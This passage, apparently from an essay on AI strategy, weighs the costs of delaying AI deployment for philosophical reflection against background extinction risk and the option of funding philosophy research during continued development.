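"Impossible" means that the delay would not be worthwhile even if success were certain afterwards. A background risk of 1 percent a year rules out the century that Dai thinks philosophy needs, and even 0.1 percent a year rules out a long reflection of a thousand years. The threshold stays below 50 percent over a thousand years only if the annual risk is about 1 in 4,500 or lower. This supports Ord's view that humanity should deal with urgent threats to its survival before it begins a long reflection.

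The starting chance matters as well. For someone who puts it at 80 percent, a 50-year delay is justified at the lower background risk only if the later chance exceeds 84 percent, and it can't be justified at the higher risk. Optimists about AI should therefore be much less willing to wait than pessimists, even if both have the same values.

A version of the rule can also be used to decide when to stop waiting. According to Bostrom's summary of Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when safety improves at the same proportional rate as the background risk. If the chance of success is 40 percent and the background risk is 1 percent a year, another year of waiting has to raise the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the background risk is 0.1 percent, it has to add only 0.04 points. Philosophers might achieve the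 smaller gain by persuading developers to avoid one bad policy. But nobody can measure a change that small, so people would have to guess whether the condition still held.

Above all, the rule gives no weight to what AI might have done for the people who would die during a delay, about 3.1 billion over 50 years at today's rate. That is reasonable on the total view, because these losses are tiny compared with the whole future, but on a person-affecting view it omits almost everything that matters.

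It also treats every outcome as either good or worthless, although a future with some philosophical mistakes might still be worth having. Civilisation might also recover from a catastrophe such as a nuclear war and try again, which would make waiting less risky for humanity, though the people who lived through the war would still suffer. Finally, $q_D$ could be lower than $q_0$, for example if a less careful developer or a repressive government gained power because of the pause.

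### Research without a slowdown

Funding philosophy research while AI development continues would avoid nearly all these drawbacks of delay. It would not postpone cures, give competitors a lead or require enforcement. People with different views about population ethics could also support it, because no one would die earlier as a result.

Hiring 50 people for a year at \$200,000 each would cost \$10 million and provide as much working time as ten researchers would gain from a five-year pause. Losing the other work those people would have done matters more than the money. A philosopher who could help make AI systems honest, or keep them under human control, might reduce a danger to everyone now alive. Work on population ethics is less likely to help people now alive, so someone with a person-affecting view may prefer the technical work.

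Research could also make developers bolder. Binder found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He therefore warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a selfish developer will launch as soon as the risk to its own survival falls to 20 percent, while humanity should wait for 3 percent. Research that cuts the risk from 25 percent to 20 would then lead the developer to launch when it would otherwise have waited. Something similar could happen with philosophy if a company treated an unfinished research programme as proof that it had dealt with the moral questions.

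The main disadvantage is that the research has to fit into the time left. Funders can hire more people to write and check arguments, but they can't give voters and officials more years to get used to the conclusions.
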